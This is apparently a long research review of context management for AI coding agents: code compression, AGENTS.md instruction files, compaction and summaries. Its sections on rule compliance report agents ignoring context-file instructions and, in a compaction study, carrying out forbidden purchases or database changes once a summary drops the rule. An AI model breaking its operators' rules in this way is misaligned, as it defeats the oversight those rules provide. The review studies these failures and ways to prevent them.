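
Every version included the suspected location, so a hint about where to edit can't explain the gains. The models solved only four to eight more tasks with all the retrieved code than with none, but 17 to 30 more with a selection about a sixth as long. The selection beat all the retrieved code by 2.0 to 4.6 points, which is within the range that Bjarnason and colleagues saw between identical runs, but it did better with all three models.

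These results suggest that some surrounding code does help. That is compatible with Sam-Bodden's finding, because his outlines contained names and parameters but left out what the functions do. In one of Jia and colleagues' examples, a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib, the successful fix depended on a line inside a method for resizing windows, and an outline would have omitted that line.

Compressing code can also make edits fail. Jia and colleagues examined 30 cases in which GPT-5.2 resolved a task with all the retrieved code but failed with a compressed version. In 17 of them, the compression had broken the structure of the code. *Skip the Compressor* (2026) describes a model that wrote an edit for a line that wasn't in the file, because a compressor had altered the text the model was given. The paper favors selecting whole files, but a compressor designed for code did just as well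 when it started from the same files, so choosing the right files seems to matter more than whether they are trimmed.

### With more steps and the ability to run tests

The biggest weakness of Sam-Bodden's experiment is that the model couldn't open a missing file, run the tests or try again, as real agents can. *Context Pruning for Coding Agents via Multi-Rubric Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model than the one he used, resolved 75.6% of SWE-bench Verified in mini-SWE-agent. The full benchmark includes many easier tasks, but that is still far above 25 out of 70 (36%).

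His short contexts also showed the model which functions to change, while the whole files did not mark them. Edited code may therefore have outperformed whole files because of this hint and not because the text was shorter. He acknowledges both problems and lists a multi-step version as future work. Nobody else appears to have published one, so the result rests on one author, one model and one programming language. He released his code and data, and the main experiment cost only about $20 in model calls.

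*SWE-Pruner* (2026), which trims what an agent reads as it works, is the closest multi-step evidence on shorter file contents. The agent resolved 64% of tasks with trimming and 62% without, and trimming cut token use by 31%. The two-point difference is too small to show an improvement, but there is no sign that trimming did harm.

Tokens per resolved task is also a less useful measure once an agent takes many steps. *TurnCost* (2026) found that the number of model calls explained 84% of the variation in the cost of a run (on a logarithmic scale), while the size of the tool output explained 4%. *An Empirical Cost Attribution of Context-Compression Gateways in Multi-Turn Coding Agents* (2026) also found that the number of turns determines the cost.

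Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ORACLE-SWE*, told a coding agent which lines the developers had changed, but didn't restrict what it could read. The agent could search, edit and run code for up to 120 steps. Across three benchmarks, its success rate on bug fixes rose from 23.2% to 37.1%, and over all tasks the average number of files it read fell from 8.0 to 4.0. The 14-point gain in success rate is larger than the 9-point gap between edited code and whole files in Sam-Bodden's experiment, so knowing the location could account for that whole gap. His model didn't have to find the right files, though, so the location was probably worth less to it.

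Seeing the tests that the fix had to pass helped the agent much more. When Li and colleagues provided them, its success rate on bug fixes rose to 67.3%. The same tests decide the score, so the comparison favors this kind of information. But when they replaced the test code with a plain description of the required behavior, the gain shrank by only about 4 points. For the Auckland bug, that description could be one sentence saying that an invoice must carry the date in the customer's time zone.

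## Instruction files for agents: the AGENTS.md trials

A description of the right behavior for one bug helps with that bug only. For knowledge that applies to every task, teams write a context file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, and the harness adds it to the context automatically. For the accounting program with the Auckland bug, the file might include these two lines:

```
- The date library must return universal time, because tax reports depend on it.
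- Source code is in src/ and tests are in tests/.
```

The line about dates is useful because with it the agent could have gone straight to the export routine without first breaking the tax reports. The line about folders is redundant, since one directory listing shows the same thing. Both lines take up space in the context for every task. Researchers ran several trials in 2026 to measure whether files made of such lines help on balance.

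### What the files contain

Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, checked 22,854 popular, active GitHub projects in October 2026. Of these, 26.3% had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in the top folder, as did 59.6% of the 89 projects with the most stars. Many projects have both files, in which case CLAUDE.md usually just points to AGENTS.md. Claude Code began to support AGENTS.md only in September 2026.

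The median project had 818 words of instructions. On average, just over half of the statements were rules, and most of the rest described the project. About 78% of projects prohibited something, but prohibitions averaged only 16% of a project's instructions. Three quarters of all instructions gave no reason. Language models labeled the statements, and when classifying them as rules or descriptions, their labels matched a human reviewer's in a little over 80% of cases.

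Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, studied 2,303 context files from 1,925 repositories where agents already contribute code. They labeled a sample of 332 by hand:

| Topic | Share of files |
|---|---|
| Testing | 75.9% |
| Implementation details, such as coding style | 70.8% |
| Architecture | 68.1% |
| Development process | 65.1% |
| Building and running the program | 63.0% |
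| System overview | 59.0% |
| Security | 14.8% |
| Performance | 14.5% |

Most of these files had more than one commit (59% to 67%, depending on the tool), typically one to three days apart. In a sample of 100 later edits, 66 added instructions, 32 reworded existing ones and only 19 deleted any. Because developers add instructions more often than they delete them, the files can easily keep lines that have become redundant or wrong.

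### When the harness loads them

At the start of a session, Claude Code loads every CLAUDE.md in the current folder and the folders above it. It loads a subfolder's CLAUDE.md only when it reads something in that subfolder, according to Anthropic. Teams can also write rules that load only when the agent works with files in certain locations. Anthropic recommends fewer than 200 lines per file, because longer files use more context and the model follows them less reliably. Splitting a long file into several imported ones doesn't save context, since the imports load at the start too.

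OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* describes how Codex joins instruction files, in order from the project's top folder down to the current folder. By default, Codex stops adding files when their combined size reaches 32 KiB, or about 8,000 tokens at four characters per token. If two files conflict, the one nearer the current folder takes precedence because it comes later in the prompt. But no program enforces this, so the outcome depends on the model.

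Loading a file on demand saves space, but the file may load too late. The Auckland agent edited the date function before it had opened the tax module. A warning in the tax module's folder would have loaded only after the wrong edit, but one in the date library's folder would have loaded in time. Whoever places the warning has to guess where an agent will go wrong. According to Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code*, compaction also removes a subfolder's file from the context until the agent returns to that folder.

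### No file, a generated file and a developer's file

The largest trial, *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), included about 4,000 agent runs. The usual benchmarks contain no context files written by developers, so the researchers built a new one with 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects that have them. Most of the original pull requests lacked usable tests, so Codex wrote a task description and tests for each one from the finished change. The researchers checked these and loosened the tests for 25 tasks. They also used 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench, whose projects have no developer-written context files.

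Each agent attempted each task once without a context file and once with a file generated by the agent's own setup command. On the new benchmark, it also attempted each task with the developers' file. The revised version of the paper, which first appeared in February 2026, gives these success rates:

| Agent and model | New benchmark: no file | Generated file | Developers' file | SWE-bench Lite: no file | Generated file |
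|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% | 59.9% | 58.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% | 56.6% | 54.4% |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% | 47.7% | 47.6% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% | 31.1% | 32.4% |
| Average | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% | 48.8% | 48.3% |

On the new benchmark, average success fell by about 2 points with generated files and rose by 2.4 points with the developers' files. Neither change from the no-file condition is statistically significant (*p* = 0.37 and 0.21), nor is the half-point drop on SWE-bench Lite (*p* = 0.87). Other researchers have summarized the trial both as a slight fall with generated files and as no significant effect. Both summaries are accurate, but the first rests only on the averages. Claude Code's eight-point drop amounts to only 11 tasks, with one run per condition.

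The developers' files did outperform the generated ones (*p* = 0.038). Gloaguen and colleagues report a 7% advantage, which is relative and equals about 4 percentage points. But this was one of four comparisons, and a common correction for that would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125. The result is therefore suggestive evidence that a file written by a person is better than a generated one.

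The effect on cost is much clearer. Generated files raised the average cost per task by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on the new benchmark, and the developers' files raised it by about 19%. For GPT-5.2, the average rose from 38 cents without a file to 57 cents with a generated one. The developers' files averaged 641 words, or roughly 900 tokens, so their text probably accounts for little of the increase. Gloaguen and colleagues also found no relationship between a file's length and a run's cost.

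With a context file, the agents ran more tests, searched more and read more files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never when it didn't. Part of that gap may arise because a file is more likely to mention uv if the project uses it. When the researchers deleted the testing section from the generated files, GPT-5.2's cost fell by 21% on the new benchmark and 16% on SWE-bench Lite, with no significant change in success. A team may still want the extra tests, even though they don't count toward a benchmark score.

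Overviews of the repository didn't help the agents find code. Almost all the context files generated by three of the four models contained one, as did 8 of the 12 written by developers. Yet the agents took about as many steps to reach the first file that needed changing as they did without the context files. GPT-5.1 mini took more steps, because it searched for the context file and read it, sometimes repeatedly, although the harness had already supplied its contents.

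### Faster runs, but unknown correctness

In January 2026, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues had reported what looks like the opposite result on efficiency (*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*). They ran Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex on 124 tasks from 10 repositories, once with the project's AGENTS.md and once without it. Each task came from a merged pull request that changed at most 100 lines in at most five files.

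With an AGENTS.md file, the median time per task fell 29%, from 99 to 70 seconds, and the median output fell 17%, from 2,925 to 2,440 tokens. Both differences are statistically significant. Input tokens outnumbered output tokens by about 40 to 1 and didn't change significantly, so the faster runs were not necessarily much cheaper.

Lulla and colleagues didn't test whether the code worked. They checked 50 of the tasks to confirm that the agent had made a real attempt, which rules out empty answers but not wrong ones. An agent that stopped before finding the tax module would count as more efficient than one that found it.

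### Two agents on the same tasks

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) measured both correctness and efficiency, but on far fewer tasks. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 tasks, and Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted the same 15 plus two more. The tasks came from three Python projects, and a fix counted as correct if it passed the developers' own tests. Each agent tried each of its tasks three times under each of three conditions, for 288 scored runs.

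| What the agent received | Claude Code, runs passed | Codex, runs passed |
|---|---|---|
| No context file | 24 of 45 | 30 of 51 |
| The whole AGENTS.md in the prompt | 25 of 45 | 29 of 51 |
| Wiki pages to open when needed | 25 of 45 | 27 of 51 |

The differences are tiny, but the trial could easily have missed a large effect. In Khatri's simulations, a design of this size would detect a true 30-point difference only 57% of the time, and reliably detecting a 10-point difference would take 120 to 200 tasks. Repeating each task more often helps less than adding tasks, because most tasks are either too easy or too hard for a context file to matter. Comparing the wiki pages with the AGENTS.md also doesn't isolate the effect of loading on demand, because for two of the three projects the wiki pages contained 10 to 18 times as much text.

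Khatri also examined runs that failed only a few tests, where one more fact might have let the agent pass. In one task, the program had to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent's version retried only after a request failed. He attributes such failures to a lack of programming skill, not of knowledge about the repository. This failure could also come from a missing requirement, like the one-sentence descriptions that helped so much in *ORACLE-SWE*. Either way, a general file about the project would be unlikely to include the detail the agent needed.

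One line in the AGENTS.md of opshin, a compiler project, did seem useful. It warns that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the file, Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 2.4 times per run, down from 3.7 without it, and the average run took 34 minutes instead of 45. This could be chance, since there were only five tasks, and Codex showed no such saving. But the warning is a good example of what belongs in a context file, because an agent could otherwise learn how long the suite takes only by waiting for it.

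### Rebuilding a library from its file alone

In these trials, the agent could always read the code, so it's hard to tell how much information the file carried. Polandra, Higo and Kula (2026) removed the code in *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation*. They chose five small Python libraries and five types of content: a repository overview, function descriptions, implementation details, testing, and steps for rebuilding the library. For each library, two models wrote a context file for each of the 31 possible combinations of these types, making 310 files in total. The model that wrote each file then had to rebuild the library in a folder containing only that file, and the researchers used the library's original tests to check whether it had succeeded.

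GPT-5.4 passed all the tests in 13% of its attempts, and the much smaller Gemma 4 in none. Each type of content appeared in 80 of GPT-5.4's files. Of the 80 files with rebuilding steps, 13 led to a library that passed every test, compared with 10 for testing, 9 for function descriptions, 6 for the overview and 5 for implementation details. These groups overlap, Polandra and colleagues ran each combination only once, and the generated files sometimes contained material from another category. The ranking is therefore weak evidence, though nothing in it suggests that a file should cover every topic.

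The low pass rates have little bearing on everyday use, since agents rarely have to recreate a program they can't see. But they show how much a description usually leaves out, even when a model writes it for this purpose right after reading the code.

### Why the results differ

The trials conflict most sharply over efficiency. Lulla and colleagues found shorter runs with a context file, while Gloaguen and colleagues found more steps and higher costs. Khatri suggests that the results differ because the two trials used different agents, which have difficulty with different tasks. In his own trial, 6 of the 15 shared tasks were borderline for one agent but not the other. But he describes the Gloaguen trial as a study of Claude-family agents, when three of its four agent-model pairings used other models. One of them was Codex with GPT-5.2, close to the setup that Lulla and colleagues used. That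 pairing took more steps and used 20% more reasoning tokens with the developers' files, so a difference between agents can't explain the whole conflict.

The choice of files may explain some of the difference in results. Lulla and colleagues kept only projects whose AGENTS.md covered conventions, architecture and a description of the project, while Gloaguen and colleagues took the files as they found them, including one of 24 words. The changes in the Gloaguen benchmark were also larger, averaging 119 edited lines, which is more than the maximum Lulla and colleagues allowed. An agent can spend much of its run on a small task finding the right place to edit, so a good hint might save proportionally more time. Neither trial tested that explanation.

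There is better evidence that a file's value depends on what the agent could find out without it. Gloaguen and colleagues generated context files for the repositories in their new benchmark, then removed the documentation and example code. Without that material, the generated files raised success by 2.7% on average and outperformed the developers' files. This fits the idea that generated files mostly repeat existing documentation. It also means a file could help more in a poorly documented company project than in the open-source projects used for these trials. Gloaguen's team and Khatri also used only Python projects, and the models probably already know Python's common tools well.

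The detail in the task descriptions could also hide a benefit of context files, because it might already include what the agent would otherwise learn from the file. In both trials, a model wrote the descriptions after seeing the finished change, and such descriptions tend to be more complete than a real bug report. When Gloaguen and colleagues rewrote the SWE-bench issues in this way, GPT-5.2's success rate without a context file rose from 57.0% to 70.8%. However, generated files didn't help GPT-5.2 with the original issues either, where its success rate was 54.9% with a file and 57.0% without one.

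These measures don't show whether an agent's code follows the team's rules, which is a common reason for writing a context file. If the accounting team wants every date function named a certain way, an agent that ignores the rule can still pass every test. An agent that follows it may take longer and cost more, and the trial would record only the extra time and cost.

### Whether agents obey the rules

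In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) directly studied whether agents comply with context files. They linked 621 versions of these files to 6,541 commits (saved sets of changes) that agents made in 268 repositories. They had a model write small programs to check whether the changed code followed individual instructions. A program counted only if it passed a minimum number of test cases and at least one independently written program supported it.

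Where the programs could measure compliance, agents followed the instructions more often than not. They followed some consistently and others essentially never, and compliance varied by type of instruction and by agent. A team therefore can't assume that agents will follow one rule because they follow another.

This result is less favorable than the conclusion of Gloaguen and colleagues that agents follow context files well, but they mainly measured which tools and commands agents used in controlled tasks. Voria and colleagues checked many kinds of instruction in real projects. Their method only covers what is visible in the changed files, so they could not check an instruction such as "ask before connecting to the live database". They also had no comparison without a context file, so they cannot rule out that agents complied with some rules simply because the surrounding code already did.

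Prohibitions are especially hard to evaluate with the trials' methods. A success rate doesn't measure whether an agent obeyed a rule against editing the tax module. The trials also ran agents in isolated environments, and Khatri removed credentials and blocked the commands that could have changed anything outside. Those precautions are sensible, but a trial with them in place can't show whether a written rule would have prevented the same actions. *Agent READMEs* found security guidance in only about 15% of files, so even a trial of typical files would provide little evidence about security rules.

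Rare violations are also easy to miss. Suppose an agent breaks a prohibition in 1% of sessions. In 138 independent runs, as many as each agent in the Gloaguen trial had with the developers' files, the chance of seeing no violation is

0.99¹³⁸ = 0.25

so one time in four, the rule would appear to work perfectly. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, a team would need about 300 runs without a violation, all in situations where the agent had a reason to break the rule. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested a rules file as a security boundary for four agents, but the agents rarely tried to cross the lines, which leaves little room to measure what the file prevented.

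Anthropic's documentation describes these files as context, not enforced configuration, so people still have to check whether the agent followed the rules. A developer who has written "never change the tax module" might review an agent's changes to nearby code less carefully, which could cancel out part of the rule's benefit. This effect is plausible, but the trials didn't measure it or observe how people check the agent's work.

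## Sessions longer than the context window: summaries, deletion and lost instructions

A rule in a context file can affect an agent's work only while the model receives it. In a long enough session, the harness has to shorten or remove something, which could be old test output, the tax module's source code, or the rule itself.

### How a session fills up

As the first section showed, a harness that resends the whole history sends about 10.1 million tokens over 100 turns of 2,000 (a turn is one model call and the command output that follows it). If each of *n* turns adds *a* tokens and the harness keeps only the last *m* turns, the total falls to

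*a* × [*m*(*m* + 1)/2 + (*n* − *m*)*m*]

For *m* = 10, the first ten calls carry 110,000 tokens and the other 90 carry 20,000 each, which makes 1.91 million.

Caching makes the resent text cheaper, but the window fills just as fast. A harness that deletes the oldest turn after every call also loses most of the discount, because it changes the prompt near its start each time. At the Claude Fable 5.2 prices given earlier, the input for this 100-turn session would cost:

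| What the harness keeps | Tokens sent | Of which not cached | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10.1 million | 0.2 million | $3.58 |
| The last ten turns | 1.91 million | 1.82 million | $14.58 |
| Everything up to 120,000 tokens, then deletes the oldest 60,000 | 7.1 million | 0.32 million | $3.92 |

The ten-turn window sends a fifth as many tokens as the full history but costs four times as much. Deleting rarely and in large batches avoids most of that cost. The rule in the last row comes from *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents run a simulated business. That rule would let a session continue indefinitely, whereas keeping the full history would fill a million-token window after 500 such turns.

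Real turns vary a lot in size. In *E-Commerce Bench*, Kimi K2.6 took 1,017 turns averaging 431 tokens, and Claude Opus 4.7 took 432 turns averaging 1,058. The harness deleted about three and a half times the 128,000-token budget in each case. GPT-5.5 added 2,759 tokens per turn, and the harness deleted 28 times the budget. The number of turns alone is therefore a poor predictor of how soon a session will overflow.

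*Measure Before You Manage* (2026) examined 55 coding sessions and found that tool output made up 55.5% of the text. That share fell to 40.2% when the researchers weighted each item by how long it stayed in the context, because other items were larger and stayed longer.

Most sessions end before the harness has to compact the context. *Contexture* (2026), a study of how servers handle long agent sessions, put the 90th percentile of session length at 100,000 to 228,000 tokens. One harness in the study, Hermes, compacted at 172,000 tokens, and 16% of sessions reached that length. Another, OpenClaw, compacted only when the context overflowed, which happened in 7% of sessions.

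### Does a long context lower accuracy?

The evidence from coding agents is mixed on the usual argument for removing text early, which is that models make worse use of a long context even when it fits. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko et al., 2025) compared agents that kept their full history with agents that shortened it. In three of five setups, the agent with the full history solved 1.4 to 2.8 percentage points fewer tasks than the cheapest alternative, but none of these differences is statistically significant. In a fourth setup, the agent with the full history did significantly better.

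Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, looked for a decline and found none. They gave an agent 16 rules at the start of a session, followed by up to 96 unrelated tasks, one at a time. In all seven trials, the agent obeyed every rule without rereading them as the session grew to about 140,000 tokens. In another test, they moved a necessary fact progressively further from where the agent had to use it. The success rate stayed the same up to 128,000 characters, or about 32,000 tokens. Both tests could have missed a small decline, and both used far fewer than a million tokens.

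The location of the irrelevant text did seem to matter. When Mohammadi and colleagues added unneeded documents that the agent could skip, neither Claude nor Codex did worse. When they put unneeded code inside the files the agent had to edit, Claude's success fell from two of three runs to one of six, and Codex's from two of three to two of six. These groups are far too small to measure the effect, but the direction matches the finding in *Compressing Code Context* that models fix more bugs with a selection of the retrieved code than with all of it.

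Models may lose prohibitions more easily than other information. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) cites a study by Gamage in which models broke rules about what not to do more often as a conversation grew. So accuracy can fall before the context window is full, but no study here gives the length at which this starts.

### Masking old output or summarizing it

Observation masking removes only command output. Ten turns after reading the tax module, the Auckland agent would no longer have the module's 500 lines, but it would still have its record of opening the file and its conclusions. The context still grows, but more slowly.

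In the version of compaction that Lindenbauer and colleagues tested, the harness waits until there are 31 turns. A model then summarizes the oldest 21, and the harness leaves the last ten unchanged. After another 21 turns, the model summarizes 21 more together with the previous summary. This limits the size of the context, but a detail from the first hour stays in it only if every later summary includes that detail.

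Both methods ran on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks in SWE-agent, with up to 250 turns per task. Each cell gives the resolve rate and the average cost per task:

| Model | Full history | Masking | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
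| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

In four of the five setups, masking and summaries cut the cost by 40% to 60%, and the two methods resolved about the same number of tasks. Summaries thus gained no clear advantage from their extra model calls, which accounted for up to 7% of the cost. Summaries also made some runs longer. With Gemini 2.5 Flash (no thinking), runs averaged 52 turns with summaries and 44 with masking. Lindenbauer and colleagues suggest that summaries obscure signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to stop.

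These models all date from 2025, and the savings may not hold at current prices. Yu and colleagues found in *The Physical Cost of Context* that masking increased computation once caching worked well, and the cost table above shows the same effect for deletion.

Combining masking with summaries did better than either method alone in a smaller test of 50 tasks with Qwen3-Coder. The harness masked old output from the start and asked for a summary only after many more turns. This cost 7% less than masking alone and 11% less than summaries alone. The combination became less cost-efficient when it reused the settings from the separate methods.

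### What the products do

Seven of the eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues audited compact the context once it passes a threshold. The thresholds and the protected material differ:

| Harness | When it compacts | What it keeps or restores besides the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13,000 tokens before the end of the usable window | Up to five files |
| Gemini CLI | At half the model's token limit | The latest 30% of the history |
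| Mistral Vibe | At a set number of tokens | The user's earlier messages |
| Hermes | At about half the window | The first three messages and recent ones |
| Pi | 16,384 tokens before the end of the window | The latest 20,000 tokens |
| OpenCode | When only the space reserved for output is left | The last two user turns |

Codex, the seventh, also compacts at a set number of tokens and can have OpenAI's servers write the summary. The Claude Code entry comes from an unofficial circulating copy of its source code. Any of these settings may have changed since July 2026.

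With a million-token window, Gemini CLI would compact the session at about 500,000 tokens, and Claude Code only shortly before the window is full. Compacting earlier gives the summarizing model less to read and leaves room for a retry, but the agent loses access to the original text sooner.

OpenCode also has an optional form of masking. It keeps the newest 40,000 tokens of tool output and deletes older output only if that frees more than 20,000 tokens, so it rarely changes the prompt. OpenHands used to offer ten ways of shortening the history and now offers three, while Mini-SWE-agent doesn't shorten it at all.

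A summary replaces text in the model's context, but the harness can save the original elsewhere. Hermes starts a new session at each compaction and keeps the old one in a searchable database. Pi stores every session as an append-only tree. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends keeping an unaltered record of this kind, because text that has been overwritten can't be recovered. A person investigating a bad change would also need that record.

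### Letting the agent choose what to shorten

Compressing the history at a fixed threshold can interrupt an agent halfway through a repair. In *Context as a Tool*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to decide when to compress its history, for example after finishing a subtask. The context then has three parts: the task and instructions in their original wording, a summary of earlier work, and the latest steps in full.

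To teach this, they recorded sessions without compression and afterwards inserted calls to a compression tool at suitable points, such as a change of strategy. In the resulting 20,000 training examples, an average session had 87 steps and four compressions, each of which cut about 15,600 tokens to 4,700. They then compared three agents built on the same 32-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-Coder, on SWE-bench Verified:

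| How the agent managed its context | Resolve rate |
|---|---|
| Not at all; the run ended when the window was full | 49.8% |
| Compression at a threshold | 53.8% |
| Compression when the model chose | 57.6% |

The first gap is partly due to runs that ran out of context, since the researchers had trained the model on contexts of only 65,536 tokens. The second gap, 19 tasks out of 500, is harder to interpret. Only the agent that chose when to compress had trained on sessions with compression. The threshold agent had trained on 20,000 other examples without any, so it had no practice working from summaries. The timing, the training or both may have helped. A gap of 3.8 points is also within the range that Bjarnason and colleagues saw between identical runs.

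Semenov and Dorofeev (2026), in *Beyond Compaction*, avoid summaries of the whole session. In their method, Context Window Lifecycle, the agent labels each stretch of work as exploration or action. When it starts an action, it also names the explorations the action relies on. Once the context exceeds a budget, an ordinary program decides what to delete, without calling a model:

1. It picks the oldest finished action. If there is none, it picks the oldest exploration that no remaining action relies on.
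2. It removes search results and directory listings from that stretch, then file contents and command output, then the whole stretch. For an exploration, it starts with the model's reasoning and leaves a short description at the end.
3. It checks the size after each deletion and stops as soon as the context fits.

The program never deletes the user's messages. It deletes actions first because their effects remain in the files, but an action the agent has undone leaves no effect there. In the Auckland case, the program could delete the records of the first edit and of the tax test failure it caused. The restored date function would show no trace of either, so the agent might try the same fix again.

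The main experiment used GPT-5.4 and a budget of 80,000 tokens. The agent worked through all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, in one uninterrupted session. Each full run processed more than 80 million tokens and cost about $55. Over five runs, the agent solved an average of 68.25% of the tasks, compared with 68.40% when every task began in a fresh session. On three other benchmarks, the two approaches differed by at most three points in either direction.

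This shows that a long history of finished work did little harm, but not that the program kept the right things, because none of the 89 tasks depends on another. The closest test of that was a case study in which later tasks built on earlier ones, with one run per method on each of three projects. Context Window Lifecycle cost 23% less than ordinary compaction. On the Linux kernel, the agent using compaction had to look up details again that its summary had left out, but the agent using Context Window Lifecycle got stuck in a loop on the last task until a person stepped in. The two researchers work for Kiz8, which publishes the software.

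Their tests with other budgets may be more useful to a team choosing a setting. Above 120,000 tokens, costs rose sharply and accuracy didn't improve. At about 50,000, costs fell by up to two thirds, but tasks took up to twice as long because the agent reread code that the program had deleted. The researchers partly credit their savings to a stable cached prompt. That is hard to reconcile with their warning that each deletion invalidates the cache from that point on, so the smaller context may explain more of the saving.

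### Notes in files and subagents

An agent can save information from deletion by writing it to a file. In *E-Commerce Bench*, the instructions specify exactly when the harness will delete old turns, so the agent can write down what it needs beforehand. A note takes up almost no context until the agent reads it again, but the agent has to recognize early what will matter later.

Several products now keep notes between sessions, and Barbaste and colleagues found that the products differ mainly in who checks the notes. Codex extracts facts from finished sessions in the background, and a subagent merges them into files. Gemini CLI is the only harness in the audit that holds proposals from finished sessions in an inbox until the user reviews them. Hermes limits its two memory files to 2,200 and 1,375 characters.

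An outdated note can be worse than no note. Mohammadi and colleagues gave agents a written coding standard that contradicted the working code in the same repository. In all 39 trials, the agents followed the document, even when it required the worse practice, such as storing money as fractions instead of whole cents. In a separate comparison with 3,385 scored decisions, agents wrote the better form every time with a correct standard, 33% of the time with no standard, and never with a wrong one. The standards were written for the experiment rather than taken from agents' own notes, but a note containing an outdated rule would probably have the same effect.

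Subagents can save a lot of context space. Semenov and Dorofeev describe a similar method, Context-Folding, in which an agent is trained to open and close side sessions. The agent keeps its main context near 8,000 tokens while processing more than 100,000 in total.

The gain from subagents depends on how separate the tasks are. Mohammadi and colleagues found that on 12 unrelated fixes, Claude succeeded in all three runs with subagents and all three without, but finished 30% faster with them. On a migration in which many files had to stay consistent, Codex succeeded in two of six runs with subagents and all three without, while Claude succeeded in one of six with them and one of three without. These are too few runs to be conclusive, but the pattern is plausible because a subagent that changes the date library can't account for a rule that only another subagent has read.

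### Rules that disappear from summaries

A person who sees an agent obey a rule has little reason to repeat it. Chen tested whether agents still follow such rules after compaction. Each of nine scenarios starts with a rule, such as a ban on purchases above $100 or on database changes outside one cloud region. The agent then gets a series of harmless tasks, followed by a request that would break the rule if carried out as given. A program checks the agent's final command for the forbidden effect. Chen ran each scenario three times on seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini, for a total of 189 episodes per condition.

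| What the agent had at the time of the request | Rule broken |
|---|---|
| No rule at any point | 47% |
| The full history, including the rule | 0% |
| A summary of the history | 30% |
| A summary, with the rule added back word for word | 0% |

Models varied widely around the average. After compaction, GLM-5.1 never broke a rule and Gemini 3.5 Flash broke one in 4% of episodes, but DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5 broke one in 59%.

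Agents broke the rule because the summary left it out, not because the session was long. Three models checked 81 of the summaries for the rule. Agents had broken it in 40% of the cases where the summary omitted it and in none where the summary kept it. Chen also edited the summary by hand in a test with GLM-5.1. The agent broke the rule 60% of the time when it was missing from the summary, but never did so once it was restored.

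Violations of organization-specific rules rose the most, from 0% to 50%. Violations of general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, rose by only 6 points. Models tend to respect these norms without being told, but their training doesn't cover a particular company's spending limit or cloud region, or the accounting team's rule about the tax module.

The effect of compaction also depended on where the rule was. In a test with three models, compaction did not increase violations when the rule was in the system message, which contains the operator's instructions and is kept unchanged by the harness. Violations rose by 50 percentage points when the rule came from the user, 45 when it was in a memory entry, and 33 when it was in a tool's output. Deleting the oldest turns led to violations in 38% of episodes, compared with 26% for summarizing them and none for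 a method that always kept the oldest turn.

The remedy in the last row of the table is constraint pinning, in which the harness stores the rule separately and puts it back after every compaction. This adds about 47 tokens. Pinning didn't make the agents overcautious, since they completed 99% of similar but permitted requests, compared with 90% when the rule was only in the history. Some designs already do part of this. Mistral Vibe restores the user's messages and Context Window Lifecycle never deletes them, so both would preserve a rule the user had typed but not one the agent had read in a file. Pinning also requires a rule that someone can quote, and unlike a block in the harness, it can't stop an agent that ignores the rule.

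The 30% is not an estimate for everyday coding, because the scenarios involve emails, purchases and database commands, and Chen deliberately made the summaries very short. With a 300-word limit, 88% of the rules survived and violations fell to 7%, while with a 15-word limit, 23% survived and violations reached 28%. Summaries in products can be much longer than 300 words, but a long session may go through several compactions, and in Chen's test violations rose to 78% after four.

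### What an agent does without a fact it needs

Any of these methods can remove a fact that a later edit depends on. Mohammadi and colleagues call the shortfall coherence debt. If *C* is the set of facts an edit requires, *R* the facts in the context and *K* the facts the model knows from training, the debt is

*D* = |*C* \ (*R* ∪ *K*)|

or the number of required facts that the model has from neither source. For the first Auckland edit, it was at least one: the model didn't know that tax reports need universal time.

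In the main test, the agent had to make eight separate changes. Each involved three files that had to agree on a random value, which the agent could find only in a fourth file. Because the values were random, *K* was empty. The researchers removed some of them and ran 32 hidden tests, four per change:

| Values removed, of 8 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median tests passed, of 32 | 32 | 24 | 16 | 8 | 0 |

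Each missing value caused exactly the four tests that depended on it to fail, and extra effort didn't help. In a similar comparison, Claude Haiku used 5.7 million input tokens to reach the same result that Claude Opus reached with 460,000, and both failed about half the tests when half the values were missing.

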